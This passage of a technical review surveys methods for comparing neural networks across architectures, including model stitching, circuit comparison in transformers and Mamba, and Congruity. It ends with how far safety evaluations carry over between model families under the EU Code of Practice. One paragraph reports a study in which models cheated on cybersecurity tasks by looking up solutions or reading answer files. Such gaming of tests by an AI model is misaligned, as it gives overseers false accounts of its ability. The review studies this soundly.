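3. Insert a map T between them and train only T. It is normally affine, meaning that it multiplies the activity by a matrix and adds a constant. A more flexible map could solve the task by itself.
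4. Measure the stitched network on new inputs and compare it with the end model alone.

The two-by-two networks from the first section are a simple test case. Their hidden layers hold h and Ah, so T = A joins the original network to the altered one, and T = A⁻¹ joins the altered network to the original. Both combined networks give exactly the right outputs, although the CKA between the two original hidden layers was only 0.41 on the three inputs in the previous section.

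Researchers train T in one of three ways, and each has a typical error.

| Training objective | What T has to achieve | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Task labels | The stitched network gives the correct labels | Overstates similarity, since any activity that produces the right answer will do |
| End model's outputs | The stitched network gives the same probabilities as the end model | Overstates similarity for the same reason |
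| Direct matching | T reproduces the end model's own activity at the cut | Understates similarity, since it counts differences that later layers ignore |

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) calls the first two objectives forgiving and the third penalizing. Suppose the end model's layer holds two independent numbers with equal variance, but its later layers use only the first. If the front model computes only that first number, a stitch trained on labels works perfectly, but direct matching can reproduce only half the layer's variance.

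### Joining layers of different shapes

A convolutional layer holds a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers called channels. The usual stitch applies the same affine map at every position, and the map can change the number of channels. If the grids differ in size, researchers also resize one of them. In a transformer, the stitch applies the same map to every token. Language models may divide text into tokens differently, so Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, compare activity only at points in the text where a token ends in every model.

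In *Model Stitching*, an early attempt to stitch across architectures, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs, connecting every block of one network to every block of the other. A layer could be stitched successfully to almost every layer at the same relative depth or earlier in the receiving network, although they had expected it to work with only one or two layers at a similar depth. Activity from near the end of one network could enter an early layer of another, pass through most of the processing a second time, and still give close to 90% accuracy.

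Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. The front model may keep all the information that the end model needs, or at least the class of the image. Or the stitch may "hack" the end model by producing unusual activity that happens to give the right answer. They compared the stitches' output with the end model's normal activity, but the differences were too inconsistent to show which explanation was right.

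### Activity outside the normal range

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found good evidence for the second explanation. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed within each design. For each layer, they also trained a detector to distinguish the layer's usual activity from its activity on unrelated images. When they trained stitches on task labels, the detectors often completely separated the stitched activity from the usual activity, even though the stitched networks were accurate. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself.

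They then checked whether each method identifies the right layer as the most similar one. Within one network, that should be the layer itself. Between two networks trained from different seeds, it should be the layer at the same position. Random guessing would be right about 12% of the time for the ResNets and 8% for the transformers.

| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two seeds, ResNet | Two seeds, transformer |
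|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by error in the activity | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

A similarity measure is unsound if it often rates a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself. Direct matching avoided this failure and kept the activity in its normal range whenever it indicated a good match. All the methods did poorly between transformers, perhaps because layers at the same position correspond less closely there.

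Balogh and Jelasity still consider label training suitable for showing that two layers are *not* similar, because stitches succeed so easily with it. But a stitch may also fail because training didn't find a good map. Hernandez and colleagues got low accuracy from direct matching even after 30 passes through the data, whereas Balogh and Jelasity calculated the map by least squares and got good results for many layers. Klabunde and colleagues also warn that training the stitch can make the results unstable.

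### Stitching models that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained networks on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. One network had to recognise the digit while the colour varied at random, and another had to recognise the colour while the digit varied. They then joined the two networks using images in which each digit always had the same colour. At every layer they tried, the digit network could use the colour network's activity, and the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone.

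Some shape information might have leaked through the colour network, so they removed the digits. They trained a network on plain coloured squares, joined it to a network trained on grey digits, and trained the stitch to turn each colour into a digit class. The combined network classified the squares with 100% accuracy at every layer where they joined the two, compared with 99% for the digit network on grey digits.

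They also replaced the front model with random noise, made by scattering points around one random centre for each class. When they stitched this noise into a network trained on ImageNet, accuracy was below 5% at the first two cut points but 97% at the third and 100% after that. The same network scores 76% on real images. Stitching activity from ten ImageNet classes into the final layer of a network trained to recognise birdsong gave 88% accuracy. They could also stitch one network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8.

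These stitches work because trained networks, especially in their later layers, group inputs of the same class into tight clusters. An affine map can send ten cluster centres to any ten places, as long as the centres are in general position in at least nine dimensions. The map therefore only has to move each cluster to a place that the end model assigns to the desired class, whatever the cluster originally represented. When Smith and colleagues spread the noise more widely around its centres, accuracy fell, as this explanation predicts.

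Direct matching can still fail to distinguish networks that use different features. Suppose a colour network represents red as (1, 0) and green as (0, 1), while a shape network represents the digit 0 as (2, 1) and the digit 1 as (−1, 3). If every 0 is red and every 1 is green, the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 3) maps the colour network's activity exactly onto the shape network's, so all three objectives are perfectly satisfied. The difference appears only on images that break this pairing, such as a green 0, which the stitched network classifies as a 1 and the shape network classifies as a 0.

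### Training the stitch on inputs the front model can't tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues look for such differences automatically. They start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels until the front model's activity at the cut is nearly the same as for a real training image. They do this for every training image, then train the stitch on the new images to match the end model's own response to each one, either its output or its activity. They test the stitch on ordinary images.

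In the colour example, the front model gives a red 0 and a red 1 the same activity, (1, 0), but the end model represents them as (2, 1) and (−1, 3). No map can send (1, 0) to both points. The best compromise is their midpoint, (0.5, 2), so the stitched network can no longer imitate the end model. Training on labels would not reveal the conflict, because each new image keeps the label of the image it came from, and the end model's response to the new image isn't used.

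The researchers tested this on ResNet-18 networks by joining four front models to the same end model, trained on CIFAR-10. The front models were the end model itself, a copy trained with another seed, a network first trained without labels, and one trained on images with a coloured pixel that revealed the class. Ordinary stitching showed high agreement in the deep layers for all four. With the new images, agreement fell further the more the front model differed from the end model, and for the pixel-trained network it fell to chance.

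A stitch can also exploit clues that neither model learned. When Athanasiadis and colleagues added revealing pixels only to the images used for stitching, ordinary stitches exploited them under every objective. The new images greatly reduced this effect, often to almost nothing.

Ordinary stitching had suggested that robust networks, which developers train on images altered to cause mistakes, work similarly to non-robust ones. The new test showed clear differences between them, and agreement was highest between two robust networks. The main results also held for another convolutional design and for vision transformers.

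This is a considerable improvement, and it applies the idea behind Lubana and colleagues' definition of mechanistic similarity, which compares the changes that two networks ignore. But it may be too strict, because the new images start as noise and a disagreement about them may never matter for real photographs. Agreement also fell when the seed changed, so a forecaster needs that result as a baseline. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they found no single objective that was best for every architecture.

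### Why one direction is not enough

A successful stitch from A to B shows at most that A's layer holds everything B's layer holds about the task. A's layer might hold more. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, express this with conditional mutual information. Let Z_A and Z_B be the activity in the two layers, and Y the correct answer. If the end model makes the best possible use of Z_B and the stitch can be any function, a perfect stitch from A to B exists exactly when

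I(Z_B; Y | Z_A) = 0.

This means that Z_B adds no information about the answer beyond what Z_A already provides. The two layers hold the same information about the task only if Z_A also adds nothing to Z_B. In practice, Almudévar and Ortega divide the stitched network's accuracy by the end model's own accuracy in each direction, then report the smaller ratio.

For example, suppose A is 95% accurate and B is 70% accurate. If the stitch from A to B reaches 70%, its ratio is 1. If the stitch from B to A also reaches 70%, its ratio is 0.74, so the score for the pair is 0.74. Someone who tested only the first direction would conclude that the layers were equivalent.

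Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers. Joining a pair in either direction often gave similar results, but for many pairs the results differed greatly. Layers nearly always scored as more similar when the stitched network had to sort images into 20 broad categories rather than 100 specific ones. Anyone forecasting that two architectures will match therefore has to specify the task as well as the layers. They joined fully connected networks only to each other and convolutional networks only to each other, and they didn't test transformers.

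Testing both directions doesn't fix the problem that Smith and colleagues found. If colour and shape each determine the answer, both layers contain full information about it, so stitching can succeed in both directions. Smith and colleagues also joined the digit network to the colour network, and at some layers the combination did better than the colour network alone.

### Joining language models from different architecture families

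In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined a transformer, Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, to a recurrent language model, RWKV-4-Raven-7B, without changing the weights of either. Both models have 32 blocks of layers.

Their adapter is more flexible than an affine map. Each model has an encoder that converts its activity into a shared space and a decoder that converts it back. The researchers train each encoder and decoder to reconstruct their own model's activity, and train the two encoders to give the same result on the same token. They use no task labels and never directly train the conversion from one model to the other. To join the models, they combine one model's encoder with the other's decoder. They use a single adapter for all the cut points, in both directions.

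The table gives accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, where guessing scores about 25%. It also gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Model | ARC-Easy | SciQ | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia alone | 65.3% | 81.0% | 16.2 |
| RWKV alone | 61.8% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| First 5 blocks of Pythia, last 27 of RWKV | 62.2% | 69.2% | 45.0 |
| First 5 blocks of RWKV, last 27 of Pythia | 59.6% | 70.9% | 93.9 |
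| First 25 blocks of Pythia, last 7 of RWKV | 59.6% | 69.9% | – |
| First 25 blocks of RWKV, last 7 of Pythia | 47.0% | 51.1% | – |
| First 5 blocks of Pythia, then its output layer | 26.8% | 30.5% | – |

The combinations work to some extent. They answered far more questions correctly than guessing would, and the two whose text the researchers examined wrote grammatical English. Five blocks of Pythia followed by RWKV did about as well as RWKV alone, and needed 84% less of the memory that Pythia's attention uses for earlier tokens. The first five blocks of Pythia can't answer the questions without the RWKV blocks (last row).

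However, no combination matched Pythia on either set of questions. Part of the loss came from the adapter. When the researchers passed Pythia's activity through the shared space and back into Pythia after 25 blocks, its SciQ score fell from 81.0% to 70.1%. Using RWKV for those 25 blocks lowered it to 51.1%, although some of that drop may have occurred because RWKV is a weaker model. The perplexities are probably high partly because the adapter was trained only on instructions and responses. For Pythia followed by RWKV, an affine map fitted to Wikipedia text reduced the perplexity from 45.0 to 21.7.

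The experiment is only weak evidence that the two architectures learned the same solution. The models share a tokenizer, a depth, a width and a pretraining collection, and the researchers trained one adapter with one seed. They also found no natural correspondence between layers. Before conversion, the average CKA was 0.05 for layers at the same position and 0.03 for the others, and a linear map could predict almost any layer of one model from almost any layer of the other. (They fitted and tested these linear maps on the same tokens, which inflates the result.)

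Accurate conversion doesn't guarantee that the end model can use the result, either. Kotama and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and Xin (2026) with small Pythia models, in which a linear map explained 88% of the variance in the receiving model's activity. Replacing that activity with the converted version still made the model worse at multi-step reasoning tasks.

Some language models can't be aligned well. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate model to Llama-3.2-3B, then tested how often the converted activity identified the matching text among 4,096 options. Every candidate succeeded either at least 90% or at most 5% of the time. They built their shared interface only from models that passed this test, so its good results don't apply to language models in general.

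### Controls for a stitching test

The seed baseline here comes from taking several networks of each architecture, trained from different seeds, and stitching them to one another in both directions. The shortfall formula from the previous section applies to these two-way scores. Fitting each stitch several times would also show how much of the variation comes from training the stitching map.

Other controls test whether the stitch itself accounts for the accuracy. Hernandez and colleagues used untrained networks as front or end models, and accuracy was generally low. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes using an untrained front model to measure unwanted learning by the stitch. This control isn't enough, because an untrained network doesn't produce the tight clusters that make misleading stitches possible. Clustered noise does, so it can be used as a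 further control. If noise with the same number of classes works as well as the real front model, high accuracy isn't evidence of what the front model learned.

It also helps to check that the end model is using information from the front model. Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, compares the end model's probability for the correct answer under three conditions:

recovery = (p_stitched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted).

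Suppose the end model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on a clean input and 0.1 on a corrupted one. If inserting the front model's activity for the clean input raises the probability on the corrupted input from 0.1 to 0.7, the recovery is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Inserting the front model's activity for the corrupted input should give a recovery near zero. Bagheri mainly proposes agreeing on a common format for the activity before training, which would make compatibility a design requirement instead of something to forecast. In his experiments, models that did equally well on their own tasks could still fail to exchange activity.

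The most important control is to test the stitched network on inputs where the possible solutions give different answers. Counting and nesting give the same answers on familiar strings of brackets, so a stitch trained on labels to connect a counting transformer to a nesting one could score perfectly. Researchers could fit the stitch on familiar strings and then test it on strings like ")(". If the stitched network usually rejects these strings when its front layers come from another nesting transformer, but accepts them when its front layers come from a counting transformer, the two kinds of model already differ before the cut.

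## Checking a forecast by comparing circuits

A stitching test can show that two models already differ before a given layer, but not which components cause the difference. To find out, researchers look for the circuit behind a behaviour in each model and compare the two. This is the strictest check of a forecast, but its result depends heavily on how the researchers search for the circuits.

### How researchers find a circuit

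The search for a circuit starts with a behaviour that a model shows on many similar prompts. A common example is indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John sat down to lunch, and John passed the salt to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers usually measure this behaviour as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

In a transformer, the candidate components are the attention heads and the MLP layers. Two components share an edge if one reads what the other has written to the residual stream. The simplest test is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero, with its average, or with its output on another prompt. Activation patching is more precise. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs:

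1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the activity of every component.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that lacks the information the behaviour needs.
3. Repeat one of these runs, but give one component the activity it had in the other run.

Researchers can test whether a component is necessary by putting corrupted activity into the original run, and whether it is enough to restore the answer by putting original activity into the corrupted run. Automated methods do this for thousands of edges and remove the ones with the smallest effect, or use gradients to estimate the effects with less computation.

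Researchers then check the circuit by ablating everything outside it. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, not just the edges the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this looser test can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a layer's activity x as a sum of features,

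x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is a learned direction and fᵢ(x) is its strength. Training penalises the total strength, so only a few features are active on any input. Many of them have a recognisable meaning, such as a punctuation mark or a topic.

### Models without attention heads

Two transformers at least have the same kinds of parts. Mamba, a recurrent language model of the type known as a state-space model, has no attention heads. Each layer first applies a short convolution, which mixes the current token with the three before it to give c. It then updates a state of fixed size:

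h_new = F_a(c) ∘ h_old + F_b(c),

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. F_a determines how much of the old state remains, and F_b what the new token adds. Information can therefore travel a few tokens through the convolution or a long way through the state, whereas an attention head can read any earlier position directly.

A comparison has to use something both architectures have. Researchers can look for the same features in both models or test whether the same information reaches the same position in the text.

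In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) made what they believe is the first quantitative comparison of interpretable features in a transformer and Mamba. They chose Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which share a tokenizer and training text. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of both models, then recorded how strongly each feature activated on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature with the highest correlation.

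| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same model, with the autoencoders retrained from another seed | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

The average correlation fell below 1 mostly because the autoencoders were retrained. Changing the model seed lowered it by a further 0.05, and changing the architecture lowered it by only another 0.02. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and matching features tended to occur at the same relative depth in both models. Individual neurons showed almost no match, so the result depends on the autoencoders.

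This is fairly strong evidence that the two architectures learn similar features from the same text, but the gap of 0.02 may understate the difference between them. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidate matches in Mamba as in the second Pythia model. The best matches were also mostly simple features that respond to single tokens, which almost any model trained on the same text would learn. Features that depend on context usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. An autoencoder also captures only some of what a model represents, so rarer features could differ more.

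### An induction circuit in Mamba

Wang and colleagues also looked for Mamba's induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern by predicting B after A B … A. In a transformer, one attention head copies information about A to the position of B, and an induction head later uses that information to find and copy B.

Wang and colleagues traced Mamba's circuit by patching one route through the network at a time. The state in layer 17, just before the second A, had the largest effect. The information entered this state one token after B, where the convolution had merged A and B. Both models therefore store the link between A and B and look it up later, but Mamba stores it one position further along. The researchers call this the Off-by-One motif and can't yet explain it. They compared the circuits by inspection, without a numerical score.

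Later work found the same delay in models trained from scratch. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven architectures on associative recall. Each prompt lists keys with their values and then repeats one key, and the model must give that key's value. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3.

The researchers replaced the key in the list, which removed the link to its value, and then restored the original activity at a single position in the input to the second layer. If restoring the value's position recovers the correct answer, the first layer must have copied the key there, as in a transformer's induction circuit. If restoring the final position recovers it, the first layer has already looked up the answer. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for the widest models. Based combines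 short convolutions with a cheaper form of attention, and DeltaNet and Hyena are other alternatives to standard attention.

| Architecture | Original prompt | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 1% | 85% |
| Hyena | 30% | 2% | 2% | 30% |

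Mamba and DeltaNet do nearly as well as attention here but clearly work differently. The Based architecture moves information to the same place as attention does, but with a convolution instead of an attention head.

Arora and colleagues examined Mamba's layers and found that it also performs induction, within a single layer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task, the first convolution moved the key's information to the token after the value. The delay that Wang and colleagues saw in one pretrained model therefore probably comes from the design.

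Without its convolution, Mamba failed at associative recall. On a second task, where a key and its value could be several tokens apart, it still gave the correct answer a probability of 93%. It now stored the key at the value's position, as attention does. A forecaster would therefore need to know the task as well as the architecture. Both tasks are artificial, and ordinary text may require a mixture of these methods.

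Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, report much less agreement between Mamba-130M and GPT-2 small, an early transformer from OpenAI. They give an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of 0.23, and conclude that only 5% of features can transfer. This would mean that features that look alike often do different jobs. But the paper doesn't define these scores in its list of metrics or in the appendix section that reports them, and that section gives no baseline from models that differ only in random seed. Also, the GPT-2 model was trained on WikiText-2, which is much smaller than Mamba's training text. So these numbers are not good evidence against the 2024 comparison.

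Their ablation results are easier to interpret. On prompts with a missing fact, ablating the knowledge-related parts of the activity raised Mamba's perplexity for all nine kinds of fact, for example from 40 to 231 for capital cities. In GPT-2, a similar ablation lowered perplexity for seven of the nine. Mamba may store facts in fewer places than GPT-2, although it is hard to choose comparable parts in such different models.

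### Attention type and the number of heads that matter

Transformers also differ in whether their attention heads share keys and values. In standard attention, every head has its own query, key and value matrices, while in grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key–value head, which saves memory. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia, which uses standard attention, with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. The table shows how many heads had to be ablated, starting with the most important, to cause 80% of the possible damage to each behaviour.

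| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than model size does. The difference between the families is large, but several details weaken this explanation:

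- **Units.** Removing a shared key–value head affects six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5. Six such ablations in the 7B model could affect up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 that Pythia-6.9B needed for induction.
- **Choice of facts.** The last column uses facts that every model in the family knows. With all the facts that Pythia-6.9B itself knows, the count falls from 93 to 4.
- **Inconsistent counts.** For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's table gives one head but its text gives eight.
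- **General damage.** In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Removing it might simply disrupt how the model reads any text. Venkatesh ablated random heads in middle layers as a control, but this doesn't rule out general damage from the first layer.

The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. A controlled experiment would need to train both kinds of attention in otherwise identical models. Pythia-160M never learned the induction task, so the models should be larger, perhaps with 400 million weights. Each layer could have 16 query heads, with 16 key–value heads in one version and two in the other. Slightly wider MLP layers in the second version would keep the number of weights equal. Training each version with five seeds on each of two text collections would take 20 runs.

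Researchers should remove the output of one query head at a time in both versions, then of groups of eight, and measure how much this hurts performance on unrelated text. If the grouped version needs fewer single-head ablations on both collections, by more than the spread between seeds, then grouped attention makes circuits more concentrated. If the gap appears only when whole key–value heads are removed, it comes from how the heads are counted.

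### Testing for a shared algorithm without describing it

Working out the algorithm in each model by hand is slow. Sun and Toneva propose a test, Congruity, for whether two models use the same algorithm, even if nobody knows what it is. The idea is that changing components outside a model's circuit gives a variant with the same algorithm. If models A and B share an algorithm, A's variants should be no closer to A than B is. The procedure is:

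1. Make a variant of A and a variant of B by changing components outside their circuits.
2. Measure how well a linear map can convert the hidden representations of one model into those of another, in both directions. Score 1 if A is at least as close to its own variant as to B, and 0 otherwise.
3. Do the same for B, its variant and A.
4. Repeat this n times and add up the scores to get s. The Congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

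With n = 10, there are 20 comparisons. If a model's own variant is closer in all 20, s/n is 2 and the Congruity is 0. If it is closer in 10, as expected by chance when the models share an algorithm, the Congruity is 1. If it is closer in 13, the Congruity is 0.7.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on the hand-coded transformers described in the first section. Four of the six procedures sort a list of numbers, and the other two count duplicates. Congruity was high between models with the same procedure, even though their architectures varied. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting models, so it also seems to detect partial similarity.

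Congruity then applied its measure to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models of different sizes, using ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had also found that the circuit was consistent within each family and differed between the two. If Congruity is right, an explanation of how Pythia-160M does the task would also apply to Pythia-2.8B, but not to GPT-2.

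The agreement with earlier studies is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence, because Sun and Toneva used the circuits from those studies to decide which components to change. Researchers who use Congruity therefore still have to find a circuit, even though they don't have to interpret it. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. In GPT-2, predicting ordinary text and naming parts of speech had a Congruity of 0.48, although these are different tasks. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in data as well as design, so the score of 0.13 doesn't measure the effect of architecture alone.

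### Comparing the weights directly

Congruity compares representations on chosen inputs, so it can miss a mechanism that those inputs never activate. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid this by calculating similarity from the weights. Their measure, tensor similarity, requires networks built from multiplication instead of the usual nonlinear functions. A bilinear layer, for example, computes

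D((Lx) ∘ (Rx)),

where D, L and R are weight matrices and x includes a constant 1. The output is a polynomial in the inputs, and a table of coefficients, or tensor, describes it completely. For two such networks f and g with random inputs x drawn from a standard normal distribution, tensor similarity equals

E[f(x) · g(x)] / √(E‖f(x)‖² E‖g(x)‖²).

The researchers calculate the score layer by layer from the weights, without sampling inputs. It is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other.

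For example, a network can compute the product x₁x₂ with L = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1), or with the two rows swapped. The two sets of weights have a cosine similarity of 0 but a tensor similarity of 1. If L = (1, 0) and R = (1, 1), the network computes x₁x₂ + x₁², and its tensor similarity to the original is 0.5.

In one test, the researchers trained a classifier of house-number images to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared. Measures that used only clean images missed the change, while tensor similarity detected it and traced it to the output for 9. When they trained a bilinear layer on modular addition, tensor similarity showed that the layer's weights kept reorganising after it reached perfect accuracy on new sums.

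Tensor similarity covers bilinear layers and a form of attention that multiplies two patterns together, as well as deep networks built from them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues applied it to a two-layer language model built this way. It does not cover standard transformers or Mamba, and it requires both networks to have the same inputs, outputs and polynomial degree. When applied to whole networks, it compares their outputs on all inputs, which is stricter than any test on a dataset. It doesn't show whether the networks reach those outputs by the same steps, so researchers would have to compare corresponding parts to find out.

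### When one network has many circuits

All of these comparisons except tensor similarity face the objection that a network may not have one definite circuit. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network. As they widened the networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't produce a unique explanation either, because both algorithms they tried on the tiny network fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, but still more than one.

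Something similar happens in a real language model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of published settings, such as how to ablate a component and how to score the result. Of these, 7,561 gave a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. Two circuits with 4% overlap could therefore come from the same model.

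Circuits that look different may still describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires the model to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million weights, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Their tests did detect different mechanisms in these models.

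Mahale argues that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable in this way, because they got different examples right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of examples, hardly more than expected by chance given their accuracies (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But a third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 edges, and the smallest ones were right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing, so they can't be expected to agree. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, which leaves few errors to compare. The low kappa is therefore weak evidence that the circuits use different mechanisms. The 4% overlap is still good evidence against comparing models by their lists of edges.

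If researchers do compare edges, they need a baseline for how much circuits vary between searches of the same model, as well as between seeds. They should extract several circuits from each model with the same settings, keep the edges that recur, and check how much two circuits from the same model overlap. For Congruity, they could repeat the test with variants based on a second valid circuit.

Direct interventions are less vulnerable to the objection. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, restoring the value's position recovered all of the lost probability in the attention model and less than 1% in Mamba. The two models therefore process the prompt differently at that point, regardless of how many circuits fit each one. A matching result would be weaker evidence, because one of the many algorithms that fit the first model might also fit the second. The most useful forecast about circuits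 would therefore name an intervention and its expected result. For example, a forecaster could predict that restoring the value's position will recover at least 80% of the lost probability in eight out of ten seeds of each architecture.

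## Deciding whether a safety evaluation carries over to another model family

Developers and regulators want to know whether two models work alike partly because safety testing is slow. When one model has passed an evaluation, someone has to decide how much of the testing to repeat on a model from another family, which has its own design and training recipe. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, distinct from a test of specific capabilities. European regulators count both kinds of test as model evaluations.

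### What a developer could reuse

An evaluation leaves behind several things that a developer could apply to the second model, and they need different levels of sameness.

| What carries over | Level of sameness it needs | Check that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The test itself (prompts, tools and scoring) | None, if the new model can take the test in the same way | A trial run in which people read the transcripts |
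| A capability result | Outputs on familiar inputs | Short benchmarks, scored without cheating |
| A result about a tendency, such as cheating on tasks | Outputs on unfamiliar inputs | New runs in varied settings |
| Evidence that a safeguard works | Outputs on the inputs the safeguard will face, familiar or not | Tests of the new model with the safeguard in place |
| A white-box tool, such as a probe | Representations, or the circuit if the tool changes the model's activity | Similarity scores, stitching and interventions, followed by labelled examples |

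Straight paths through the loss landscape can't help here because two families seldom share a weight space.

Whether a safety evaluation carries over depends partly on the kind of safeguard it tested. A filter that runs as a separate program may work just as well on a new model if the new model's outputs resemble those the developer tested the filter on. But the first model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests depends on its weights, so tests of that tendency are weak evidence about a model with different weights.

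Cheating can distort capability results, even though they look like the easiest to reuse. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every transcript. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. In the other passes, they cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold, so pass rates may not even rank two model families correctly by ability.

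### The EU rule on similarly safe or safer models

The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* covers a version of this decision. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models, and its Appendix 2 relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control.

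The reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer has enough visibility into its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as access to tools) and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. It also assumes it for any other model if the developer has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the weights.
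3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model has three conditions of its own:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. On short, up-to-date benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk, all its scores are equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially increase the risk.
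3. No known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The developer must also apply a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information about the reference model, but the Code doesn't give a number for the margin.

If a model qualifies, its developer is exempt from at least two requirements for outside scrutiny. It doesn't have to arrange for independent evaluators to test the model, or give a number of them free access to it after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The measure that requires the developer's own evaluations has no such exemption. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or to complete everything it skipped for the new model. Appendix 2 doesn't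 require the developer to withdraw the new model in the meantime, although other parts of the Code could if its risks became unacceptable.

The rule therefore depends on risk scenarios, benchmark scores and known differences. It mentions architecture only as something a developer must know about the reference model. A recurrent model could in principle qualify with a transformer as its reference, without anyone comparing their representations or circuits. In practice, developers will mostly use their own earlier models as references, since they rarely have the weights and training details of competitors' models.

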